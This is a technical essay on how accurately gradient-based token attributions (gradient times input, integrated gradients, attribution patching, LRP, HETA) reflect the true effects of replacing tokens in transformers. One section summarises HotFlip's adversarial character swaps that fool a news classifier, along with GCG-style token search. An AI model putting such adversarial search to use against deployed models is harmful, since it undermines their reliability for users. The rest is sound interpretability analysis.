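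$M_i$ is a gate computed by tracing attention through the layers to the position of the predicted token, and the gates sum to 1 over all tokens. $I_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without token $i$, so it is a form of erasure. $S_i$ is the curvature term. None of the three can be negative, so HETA does not distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it.

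Nobody can store the full Hessian, so Pramanik and colleagues estimate $S_i$ from products of the Hessian with random vectors. Such a product needs no Hessian, because $Hr$ is the gradient of the single number $w\cdot r$, and one more backward pass computes it. The estimator is

$$S_i\approx\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\big\|\Pi_iH\,\Pi_ir_k\big\|_1,$$

where each $r_k$ consists of random signs and $\Pi_i$ keeps only the entries of token $i$.

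With $\Pi_i$ on both sides of $H$, only the block $H_{ii}$ remains. The estimator therefore measures curvature within a token's own embedding and omits all interactions with other tokens, although capturing them is one of the main reasons given for using the Hessian. The appendix defines $S_i$ differently, as the sum of absolute values over token $i$'s complete rows. For "not good", that definition gives 2 for each word, while the estimator gives 0 for both. Keeping the whole vector $H\,\Pi_ir_k$ instead of only token $i$'s part would include the interactions without another pass.

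Adding second-order terms doesn't help in flat regions either. Pramanik and colleagues motivate HETA with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$, whose gradient at $(0,0)$ is zero even though a larger input would raise the output. The Hessian there is also zero. They also point out that integrated gradients assigns zero weights when the baseline is $(-1,-1)$, but the function is 0 at both ends of this path, so there is no difference in output to explain.

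#### What HETA costs

The full method reportedly takes 455 seconds per 1,000 texts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on one A100 graphics card. Restricting the Hessian to its 64 strongest directions reduces this to 330 seconds. For texts of 2,048 tokens, the full method takes about 1,230 seconds, and combining the restricted Hessian with splitting the texts into overlapping windows reduces this to 580. With Llama-3.1-70B, Pramanik and colleagues compute curvature only in the last six layers.

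The paper puts the method's computational overhead at roughly 1.4 times that of gradient or perturbation methods, which is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. Besides computing Hessian products, it reruns the model once for each masked token. For 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, that is 512,000 additional runs. Finishing them in the reported 455 seconds would take about ten times the GPU's top speed at 16-bit precision, even if each run reused all the work from before the masked token. The paper also lists the same 455 seconds for texts of 512 and 1,024 tokens. The measured runs probably used some shortcut, or the figures are wrong.

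#### What the experiments found

HETA did better than every method it was compared with. In one test on GPT-J, Pramanik and colleagues intervened on the model's internal vectors for individual tokens and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. These drops had a rank correlation of 0.78 with HETA's token weights and 0.41 with the weights from plain gradients. The size of HETA's advantage varies greatly with the measure. One measure tracks how the output shifts when tokens are perturbed according to their weights. On a dataset of long-range dependencies, HETA scored 10.3 on this measure and the next best method scored 2.05. On an ordinary deletion test with the same model and data, HETA scored 0.60, the runner-up 0.59 and integrated gradients 0.52.

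Only some of these gains are due to curvature. In a test that moved evidence into a misleading context, HETA's top five tokens included at least one evidence token in 86% of cases. The figure fell to 77% without the curvature term, 73% without the divergence term and 70% without the gate, so curvature mattered least of the three. But replacing the Hessian with squared gradients lowered the deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52, which suggests that second derivatives do help. Curvature without the divergence term gave unstable weights. The rankings for active and passive versions of a sentence had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.91 when both terms were used.

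The alignment scores are the hardest to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs by joining a passage from a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. The score is the total weight on the evidence in the science passage minus the total weight on the story. According to both the main text and the appendix, the weights are normalised to add up to 1 over the paragraph. Since HETA's weights can't be negative, its score should lie between −1 and 1, but the reported values run from 4.25 to 5.10.

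A scaling factor could explain this, but neither the main text's definition nor the appendix's includes one. If the values are percentages, 5.10 would be a difference of only 0.051, and HETA would put barely more weight on the evidence than on the irrelevant story. The two definitions also count different tokens. The main text uses tokens that the model marks as important, while the appendix uses the annotated evidence and the entire story passage. The scores may still rank the methods correctly, but their size has no clear meaning.

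## How far a word replacement moves the input

Replacing a word moves the input by the distance between the two words' embeddings. The vocabulary fixes that distance, so a replacement can't move "good" just 1% of the way towards "bad". The accuracy of the first-order expansion for text therefore depends on how the score behaves over the distances between word embeddings.

### Between two embeddings

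The embeddings of a 50,000-token vocabulary are 50,000 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A network can compute a score for any vector in that space, but almost none of these vectors is the embedding of a token, and the straight line between two embeddings normally passes through no others. The gradient therefore describes how the score responds to inputs that never occurred in training.

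The responses to such inputs are surprisingly orderly. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) fed language models mixtures of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". As the mixture shifted from apples to bananas, Llama 3's answer to whether it was red moved smoothly from "yes" to "no". Its answer for the most common colour went from "red" through "green" to "yellow", so the score for "green" rises and then falls along the path. The slope of that score at "apples" may correctly describe the start of the path but poorly predict the score at "bananas".

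### Linear regions

In a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, the first-order Taylor approximation is exact until the input moves far enough to switch some ReLU on or off. Inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a linear region, or polytope.

The XOR network from the first section shows what happens at a boundary. Its output depends only on the sum $s=x_1+x_2$. The output is $s$ when $s$ is between 0 and 1, $2-s$ when $s$ is between 1 and 2, and zero elsewhere. At $s=0.5$ the slope is 1. Increasing $s$ by 0.4 stays inside the region, and the tangent model correctly predicts 0.9. Increasing $s$ by 1 crosses the boundary at $s=1$, where the slope changes from 1 to −1, so the model predicts 1.5 when the true output is 0.5.

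More generally, suppose the path to the new input crosses boundaries at fractions $t_1,t_2,\dots$ of the way, and the slope along the path changes by $c_k$ at the $k$-th one. Then

$$r=\sum_k c_k\,(1-t_k).$$

In the example, the path crosses its only boundary halfway, where the slope changes by −2, so the error is −1. A boundary near the end of the path adds little error, and slope changes of opposite sign can cancel, so the number of boundaries crossed doesn't determine the error.

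Current language models have no such exact regions. Most use smooth functions instead of the ReLU, such as GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, or SiLU, $z/(1+e^{-z})$. Both are close to a ReLU when $z$ is far from zero but bend gradually near it. Attention also multiplies and exponentiates its inputs, so even a transformer with ReLUs isn't piecewise linear. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that GELU, SiLU and softmax are smooth enough for a Taylor expansion with a bounded error. But replacing a word may still move the input too far for the approximation to be accurate.

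### Plateaus and jumps

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied the path between two prompts' activations. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector at every token position, called the residual stream. They recorded this vector after the first layer, at the last position, for two prompts, which gave $A$ and $B$. They then ran the rest of the model on the first prompt with $A+\alpha(B-A)$ in place of $A$, for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the last layer's output moved from its original value.

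In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the result depended on how similar the two prompts were. For similar pairs, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust", the output moved at a nearly constant rate. For dissimilar pairs, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in", the output hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. The difference between the logits of the two likely next words changed in the same way, so the jump is a real change in the prediction.

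The three pairs of each kind were handpicked, but a larger test supports the pattern. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, the curves became steeper in the middle as model size grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The curves were nearly straight in models with random weights and sharpened during training. This sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion version.

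The flat stretches, which Janiak and colleagues call stable regions, are much larger than linear regions. Between two dissimilar prompts there seemed to be only one jump, while hundreds or thousands of gates (units whose sign acts like a ReLU's on/off state) changed sign. The small bends from most of these sign changes evidently add up to very little.

On a plateau, the gradient gives too small an estimate of the change, as it does in a saturated unit. If the output covers 5% of its total change in the first 40% of the path, at a steady rate, the slope at the start predicts 12.5% of the true change. Close to a jump, the estimate is too large because the slope there is much steeper than the average over the path.

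This may not carry over to token weights. Janiak and colleagues changed activations after the first layer, not input embeddings, and measured the distance between output vectors instead of a class score. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

A follow-up on GPT-2 Large, the 2025 blog post *activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, found that the plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper as more layers separated the point of interpolation from the point of measurement. Most of the effect came from the MLP blocks, which process each position separately with weighted sums and GELUs. Holding their outputs fixed removed the plateaus completely, while doing the same to attention had little effect. The MLP blocks' derivatives also peaked at the jump. Every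 layer comes after the input embedding, so plateaus are probably no weaker for interpolation there, though this is an inference from the trend across layers.

### Swapping characters to fool a classifier

The earliest use of the replacement formula at scale was an attack. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, wanted to find the character changes that would do most to make a news classifier fail. Their classifier read text character by character and sorted it into four topics. Each character is a one-hot vector, so changing character $a$ to $b$ at some position removes one 1 and adds another. To first order, the loss $J$ changes by

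$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible swap at every position. After each swap, the attack recomputes the gradient at the changed text, so each estimate covers only one swap. It also keeps the ten most promising sequences of swaps instead of only the best one.

When allowed to change at most 10% of the characters, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when the wrong answer had to reach a confidence of 0.9. When the required confidence was 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one report on the Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. Random character changes were much less effective.

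The success of Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack shows that the gradient contains useful information about whole-character swaps, but it doesn't show that the individual estimates are accurate. A text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 allow almost 14,000 single swaps, and the attack needs only a few good ones, so it could succeed even if most of its estimates were wrong by a factor of five. They report success rates but don't compare estimated with true changes in the loss.

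Even a one-character edit may not be a small step. Ebrahimi and colleagues inspected the classifier's internal vectors for whole words. The nearest neighbours of "past" with an exclamation mark inserted included "pasturing" and "pasture", but the original "past" was not in the top five.

The attack succeeded on only 41 film-review sentences, or 2% of those that a classifier reading whole words had labeled correctly. The number is low mostly because Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8, and excluded function words such as "the". Without these restrictions, the attack could replace "good" with "bad", and a changed label would then be correct.

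Later search methods rely less on the estimate. *ADAPT* (2026) explains that the widely used Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on each candidate and keeps the best. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) attribute the inaccuracy of these estimates to distance. They search for glitch tokens, which a model fails to repeat when asked, and apply the first-order estimate only to the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. They then do an exact calculation for the eight most promising. Their method found about 10% more glitch tokens than the best earlier one for the same number of checks. But the earlier methods looked for unusual embeddings and used no gradients, so this comparison doesn't show how much limiting the estimate to near neighbours contributes.

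The accuracy of each gradient estimate matters more for a heatmap of token weights than for a search, because a search has a second stage that can correct the gradient's mistakes and a heatmap does not.

### Estimates checked against exact effects

The best measurements of that accuracy come from research on the internals of language models. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one internal activation with its value from a contrasting prompt, runs the rest of the model and records the change in the score. Doing this for every activation takes a lot of compute, since a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses the replacement formula, with two internal activations in place of the two embeddings.

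*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared rankings of model parts by estimated effect and by true effect in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important parts with less compute than any alternative tested, and was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated. However, it badly missed some important parts.

Saturated attention is one cause of error in the linear estimate. When a single key changes, its attention weight follows a sigmoid curve, which is almost flat near 0 and 1. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, this rise is 6.9 and brings the true weight to 0.5, while the tangent at the start predicts 0.008. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly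 and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes, and it brought most of the improvement in the case they plotted.

The other source of error is cancellation. An activation can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Estimating the indirect effect as −9.9 is an error of only 10%, but it reduces the estimated total to 0.1. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues set the gradient through one layer to zero, compute the estimates, repeat for every layer and average the absolute values. This takes one backward pass per layer and discards the sign. The correction helps less when averaging over many prompts, because a near-perfect cancellation in one prompt rarely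 recurs in another. The method with both corrections is called AtP\*.

Finding the largest effects is easier than estimating their size. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for connections between model parts explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. The fitted line suggested that the estimates were about twice the size of the exact effects, although scatter in the estimates alone could flatten the line. For the connection with the most extreme estimate, the path was curved and the tangent at its start overshot the exact effect.

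Zhang and Wang give error rates for 14 combinations of models and tasks. They take the five parts with the largest true effects, average the absolute errors and divide by the range of true effects. Some of their results, in percent:

| Model and task | First order | With second-order term | Second order, in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
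| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2, numbers | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

In the names task, the contrasting prompt swaps one name for another. In the other two tasks, it replaces the third token with a random vocabulary token. The name swaps gave first-order errors of 15% to 22% in all five models that Zhang and Wang tested on them, while random tokens gave errors of 7% to 69%. Random tokens move the input further than name swaps do, but the tasks also differ, so the comparison can't show whether the longer step causes the difference in error.

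The second-order term usually helps, but for Pythia-410M on names it overshoots and doubles the error. Splitting the path into five steps and computing a new expansion at each step fixes this. The facts task hardly improves, which is strange. Integrated gradients along the same path must add up to the exact effect with enough points, yet with ten points the error for Pythia-410M was still 63.9%. Either the score jumps somewhere between the points, or the estimates and the measured effects differ for a reason unrelated to curvature. I would not treat the 60% figures as a measure of the tangent model's error until we know which.

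Most of the linear approximation's error arises downstream of the patched unit. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and nearly uncorrelated with it. Correcting only for the unit's own curvature was worse than not correcting at all. This matters for token weights because the whole network lies downstream of an input embedding.

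In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total approximation error, and each component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Many errors on a single prompt also had the same sign. Measuring a small sample exactly and shifting all the other estimates by the sample's median error reduced the average error by up to 26%, compared with using the same computation to verify the largest estimates. Only the correction within a single prompt has an obvious counterpart for token weights, because token positions hold different words in every text.

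Agreement between estimated and exact effects in one model does not guarantee agreement in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two in models that control robots. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089 and not significant. Of all the kinds of change tested, changes to directions in the instruction had the largest positive estimated effect, but their true effect was negative.

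### Replacing tokens with their nearest neighbours

Users of a commercial language model often can't compute gradients because they only see its answers. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) starts with a definition of importance that resembles a gradient norm, the change in the model's answers per unit of change in a token as that change shrinks to zero. Tokens are discrete, so the change can't become arbitrarily small. The smallest available change is to replace the token with its nearest neighbour in an embedding space, which can come from a different model.

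One method replaces a token with each of its $k$ nearest neighbours in turn. Because the model's answers vary by chance, the method samples many answers to both the original prompt and the changed one, then compares the two sets by their similarity in meaning. This gives an effect size and a p-value for each token.

No linear approximation is involved, so there is no remainder. But replacements move the input by different distances. One token may have a near-synonym close by while another's nearest neighbour is far away, and the second can then score higher only because its replacement was more drastic. The definition divides by this distance, but Rauba and colleagues compute the effect size without doing so. They acknowledge that finding reliable neighbours is a limitation. They also had no correct answers to test against. The token rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a correlation of only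 0.14, which could reflect real differences between the models or noise in the method.

### A check to run on one's own classifier

Anyone with access to a classifier's gradients can measure the remainder directly for the replacements they care about:

1. Take a few dozen texts and compute the score and its gradient for each, with one forward and one backward pass.
2. At several positions in each text, choose replacement tokens at different distances: near neighbours, random tokens, grammatical alternatives and the baseline used for the token weights.
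3. For each replacement, compute the step length $\|e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}\|$ and the predicted change $w\cdot(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})$.
4. Run the classifier on the changed text and record the true change in the score.
5. Plot predicted against true change, with a separate panel for each range of step lengths.

Points on the diagonal are exact. The toy classifier with tanh, for the text "not good", shows what saturation looks like in such a plot. Let "never", "hardly" and "partly" have a second embedding entry of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5, between 1 for "not" and 0 for "so":

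| Replacement for "not" | Step length | Predicted change | True change | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 82% |
| "hardly" | 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.130 | 43% |
| "partly" | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.964 | 15% |
| "so" | 1 | 0.283 | 1.928 | 15% |

All four predictions have the right sign and the right order, so a correlation computed over them would look good, but only the first is usable as an estimate of size. It is therefore better to report the median error and the share of correct signs for each range of step lengths than a single correlation. A useful baseline is to predict no change at all, which the tangent model beats only if its errors are smaller than the true changes.

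The replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original. Otherwise every later token shifts position, and the formula no longer describes the change. Step lengths are comparable only within one model, because they scale with its embeddings.

Where the plot shows large errors, plotting the classifier's score for mixtures of the old and new embedding, at ten or twenty points between them, helps to find the cause. On a smooth stretch, halving a short step should cut the remainder to about a quarter, which also confirms that the code is correct. If the curve bends gently, averaging the gradients at its two ends removes the second-order error and takes one more backward pass. This average fails if the curve has plateaus with a jump between them. In the last row of the table, the slopes at both ends give an estimated change of 0.28 and the slope halfway gives 4, while the true change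 is 1.93.

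## Normalisation and attention layers

Most current text classifiers are transformers, whose normalisation and attention layers distort gradient times input. Normalisation can bring a token's weight close to zero however much the token matters, and attention can make the weights' total have the wrong sign. A common remedy is to treat part of the network as constant during the backward pass. The result is still a linear model with one set of weights per text, but it isn't the tangent model.

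### What the layers compute

Normalisation layers keep the numbers inside a deep network in a similar range. LayerNorm works on one token's vector $x$ at a time. It subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_j=\frac{x_j-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\varepsilon}}\,\gamma_j+\beta_j.$$

Training sets $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$, and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. RMSNorm skips the mean and the shift $\beta_j$. For a vector with $N$ entries it computes

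$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j=\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_kx_k^2+\varepsilon}}\,\gamma_j.$$

Softmax attention, as in the one-layer classifier described earlier, averages the tokens' vectors, weighting each by how well its key matches the query.

Normalisation and attention layers both multiply vectors by factors that depend on the input. LayerNorm and RMSNorm multiply by one over a square root, and attention multiplies by the attention weights. The gradient therefore has one term for the change in the vector and another for the change in the factor, like the value and attention terms of the one-layer classifier.

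### Why normalisation cancels gradient times input

Leave out $\varepsilon$ for now. If every entry of $x$ doubles, the number that the layer divides by doubles too, and the output stays the same. So the output is a function with $f(cx)=f(x)$ for every $c>0$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

$$0=\frac{d}{dc}f(cx)\Big|_{c=1}=\nabla f(x)\cdot x.$$

The gradient is orthogonal to the input, which means that gradient times input is exactly zero.

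Take $f(x)=x_1/|x|$, where $|x|$ is the length of the vector. Up to a constant factor, this is the first output of RMSNorm for a vector with two entries. At $x=(3,4)$ it returns $3/5=0.6$. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=\frac{x_2^2}{|x|^3}=\frac{16}{125}=0.128,\qquad\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}=-\frac{x_1x_2}{|x|^3}=-\frac{12}{125}=-0.096,$$

and the dot product with the input is $3\times0.128-4\times0.096=0$.

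The gradient norm is 0.16, so the output depends on this vector, but only on its direction. Gradient times input measures the effect of rescaling the vector, and normalisation removes that effect.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much survives when $\varepsilon$ is not zero. Let $y$ be the output of LayerNorm before it applies $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Their Proposition 3.2 is equivalent to

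$$\sum_ix_i\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\sum_jy_j\frac{\partial S}{\partial y_j}.$$

The same argument with $c$ proves this. Replacing $x$ by $cx$ turns the square root into $\sqrt{c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)+\varepsilon}$, and the derivative of $y_j$ with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ is $y_j\,\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x))$. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the total remains after the step back through the layer. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives the loss as 99% for these values, but the formula gives 99.9999%.

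Normalisation and attention layers fail to satisfy a property that Ali and colleagues call conservation. They define the relevance of an entry as the entry multiplied by the score's derivative with respect to it, and a layer conserves relevance when the total is the same before and after the layer. If every layer conserves relevance, the token weights add up to the score.

How much normalisation distorts a token's weight depends on whether the token can influence the score without first passing through a normalisation layer. In a one-layer transformer that normalises each vector before attention and computes its score at the last position, an earlier token reaches that position only as a normalised vector. Its original length therefore has almost no effect on the score, and its gradient times input is practically zero. With a second layer, a skip connection also carries the original vector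 past the first normalisation. The vector's length relative to what the first layer added to it can then affect the score, so the weight need not be near zero.

### A straight path from zero

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path, which might seem to solve the problem. For a zero baseline, let $w_t(\alpha e)$ be the gradient at token $t$ after a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, and let

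$$h_t(\alpha)=w_t(\alpha e)\cdot e_t.$$

Integrated gradients sets the token's weight to the average of $h_t$ over the path, while gradient times input sets it to $h_t(1)$, the value at the end of the path. If $h_t$ is constant, the two weights are equal.

This happens in a linear model or a ReLU network without biases, where the gradient is the same all along the line from zero. It also happens if the score does not depend on the length of each token's vector, because $h_t(\alpha)$ is then zero for every $\alpha$ above zero, by the same argument as before.

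In the second situation, the whole difference between the score and the baseline's score comes from a jump next to zero. In the example, adding $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ under the square root makes the output $3\alpha/\sqrt{25\alpha^2+\varepsilon}$, which completes 98% of its rise from 0 to 0.6 in the first thousandth of the path. A sum over 50 evenly spaced midpoints gives about 0.0005 instead of 0.6. Running the completeness check would reveal this error.

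This cancellation could explain some poor results on BERT. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared token weights with the change in BERT's logit when one token at a time was masked. For integrated gradients, the average correlation was −0.05 on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and 0.00 on IMDB reviews. BERT adds a position vector and a segment vector to each token's embedding and applies LayerNorm to the sum. If the path shrinks that sum to zero, the cancellation is almost complete and the weights are mostly numerical residue. If it shrinks only the token's own embedding, the argument fails because the position vector remains and the direction of the sum changes along the path. The argument also fails for a path that starts from the output of the first LayerNorm. This explanation, both for these correlations and for the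 BERT precision figures in the next section, is therefore an inference that depends on which vector the score was differentiated with respect to.

### Attention and the total of the weights

Attention violates conservation for a different reason. Multiply all the vectors that enter an attention layer by $c$. The values grow by a factor of $c$, but each matching score is a product of a query and a key, so it grows by $c^2$ and the attention weights shift. For an output $y=\sum_ip_ix_i$ with attention weights $p_i$ and matching scores $q_i$, the derivative at $c=1$ is

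$$y+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,x).$$

The covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. Ali and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 has the same extra term, multiplied by the gradient at each output and summed over outputs. They assume that the scores and vectors average to zero, "mainly" to get a simple equation. The assumption is unnecessary, because each of the two terms in their general formula equals the covariance without it.

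The earlier example of two tokens with attention weights of 0.2 and 0.8 shows how large the term can be. The first entry of each token's vector is its value, and the second is its key. Suppose the vectors are $(5,0)$ and $(0,1.386)$ and the query is 1. The matching scores are then 0 and 1.386, which give those attention weights and an output of 1.

| Vector | Gradient times input | With attention held constant | Drop in output if set to zero |
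|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second token | −1.11 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Query | −1.11 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Sum | −1.22 | 1 | −2 |

The output is 1, but gradient times input adds up to −1.22. Ali and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a transformer trained on images of digits, where the sums of the weights were almost anticorrelated with the scores.

The individual weights in the first column are still sensible. The second token draws attention away from the first, so removing it raises the output from 1 to 2.5. Gradient times input estimates a rise of 1.11. Holding the attention weights constant restores the correct total but gives the second token a weight of zero, so in this example the explanation loses its information about how attention was distributed.

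### Holding the factors constant

Ali and colleagues nevertheless recommend holding attention weights and normalisation factors constant. The forward pass stays the same, but in the backward pass a command usually called "detach" stops the gradient from flowing through the attention weights and the square root in LayerNorm. Gradient times input in this modified network then gives the token weights. The method is an instance of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family of modified backward passes mentioned earlier. It is also faster than ordinary gradient times input because the backward pass requires less computation. On the sentiment treebank, an explanation took 0.012 seconds instead of 0.017.

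Two tests evaluate the token ranking. The activation test starts with a text made up entirely of unknown-word tokens and restores the real tokens, starting with the one with the highest weight. It measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The pruning test replaces tokens with the unknown-word token, starting with the one with the smallest absolute weight, and measures the squared change in the logits.

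| Test and dataset | Gradient times input | Attention constant | Normalisation constant | Both constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, IMDB (higher is better) | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Activation, sentiment treebank | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Activation, hate speech in tweets | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Pruning, IMDB (lower is better) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
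| Pruning, sentiment treebank | 2.10 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| Pruning, sentiment in tweets | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Holding both constant gave the best result on all nine datasets, which also included molecules and images. Most of the improvement came from normalisation. Holding only the attention weights constant made pruning slightly worse on three of the nine. Ordinary gradient times input was far better than a random order (0.664 for activation on the treebank), so the cancellation in these networks can't have been complete.

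The text classifiers took their embeddings from BERT. The one for the treebank classified only 81.3% of the test sentences correctly, a lower share than the recurrent networks that Li and colleagues trained on sentences from the same collection in 2015.

### Reproducing an output and predicting its changes

For $x_1/|x|$ at $(3,4)$, holding the factor $1/|x|$ constant at $1/5$ leaves the linear function $0.2\,x_1$. Its weights are $(0.2,0)$, and it reproduces the output exactly, since $0.2\times3=0.6$. The tangent model has the weights $(0.128,-0.096)$ and needs a constant of 0.6 to do the same. The two functions make different predictions when the input changes:

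| New input | True output | Tangent model | Factor held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.3, 4) | 0.636 | 0.638 | 0.66 |
| (6, 8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 0.984 | 0.6 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 0.216 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

For the small change in the first row, the frozen function's error is about twelve times the tangent model's. The tangent model is at least as accurate for small enough changes because it has the correct slope by definition, while the frozen function generally doesn't. For large changes, either can be better. (The last row uses a small $\varepsilon$, which makes the output at zero equal to zero.) Reproducing an output and predicting how it changes therefore need separate tests, since a test of either gives little evidence about the other.

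Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied the first property to whole models. Current language models mostly have no biases, so almost every step in them multiplies a vector by something. Golden held attention weights and normalisation factors constant and also froze part of each activation function. For example, freezing the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in SiLU leaves a linear function of $z$. The whole model then becomes one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the results should give the model's final vector, which the model uses to compute the next token's logits.

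For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices rebuilt the final vectors of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying the ordinary derivatives by the embeddings in the same way gave vectors far from the correct ones. However, the matrices give this accuracy only for this exact input. Golden points out that the match fails even for inputs very close to it, and every new text needs new matrices.

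The tiny error confirms that the code is right, but it is weak evidence that the matrices explain the model. Once the factors are constant, the algebra guarantees a match up to rounding error. Many other linear functions pass the same test. In the example, the weights $(0,0.15)$ also give 0.6 at $(3,4)$, but they assign the whole output to the wrong entry. Golden then translated the dominant directions of the matrices into words and found "most", the most likely next word, along with "bridge" and "Marin". Those patterns may well be informative, but showing this requires separate evidence.

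The distinction also matters when using frozen weights to look for bias. Ali and colleagues applied their method to a DistilBERT classifier of film reviews and compared the weights of names. "Lee", "barry" and "coen" were among the names that pushed reviews most strongly towards positive, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed them towards negative. The weights did not differ consistently between male and female names. These weights divide up the scores of existing reviews, so they don't establish whether replacing "chan" with "lee" would raise a review's score. Testing that takes one extra run per review.

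### Several ways to divide a product

Holding one factor of a product constant requires choosing which one. Suppose a network multiplies a gate of 2 by a value of 3. Gradient times input assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12, twice the output. Freezing the gate assigns 0 to the gate and 6 to the value. The half rule halves the gradient and assigns 3 to each. Under both freezing and the half rule, the shares add up to the output, but removing either number would lower the output by 6, the amount gradient times input assigns to each.

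AttnLRP, a method by Achtibat and colleagues, passes relevance through the attention weights. It divides the relevance of the product of attention weights and values equally between the two, and uses the ordinary derivative for the softmax, so queries and keys also receive relevance. In the example with two tokens, it gives 0.5 to the first token and −0.28 each to the second token and the query. These values have the right signs but are much smaller in magnitude than the true effects.

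The rule keeps the normalisation factor constant, and the justification is a Taylor expansion of the layer around zero instead of around the actual input. At zero, each output depends only on its own entry, so that entry receives all of the output's relevance. This supports the way the rule divides the output, but it doesn't make the expansion accurate at the actual input, because the slope at zero is $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or 1,000 for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

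For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of their weights, once from the lowest and once from the highest, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area is better:

| Token weights | IMDB reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
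| Attention and normalisation constant | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

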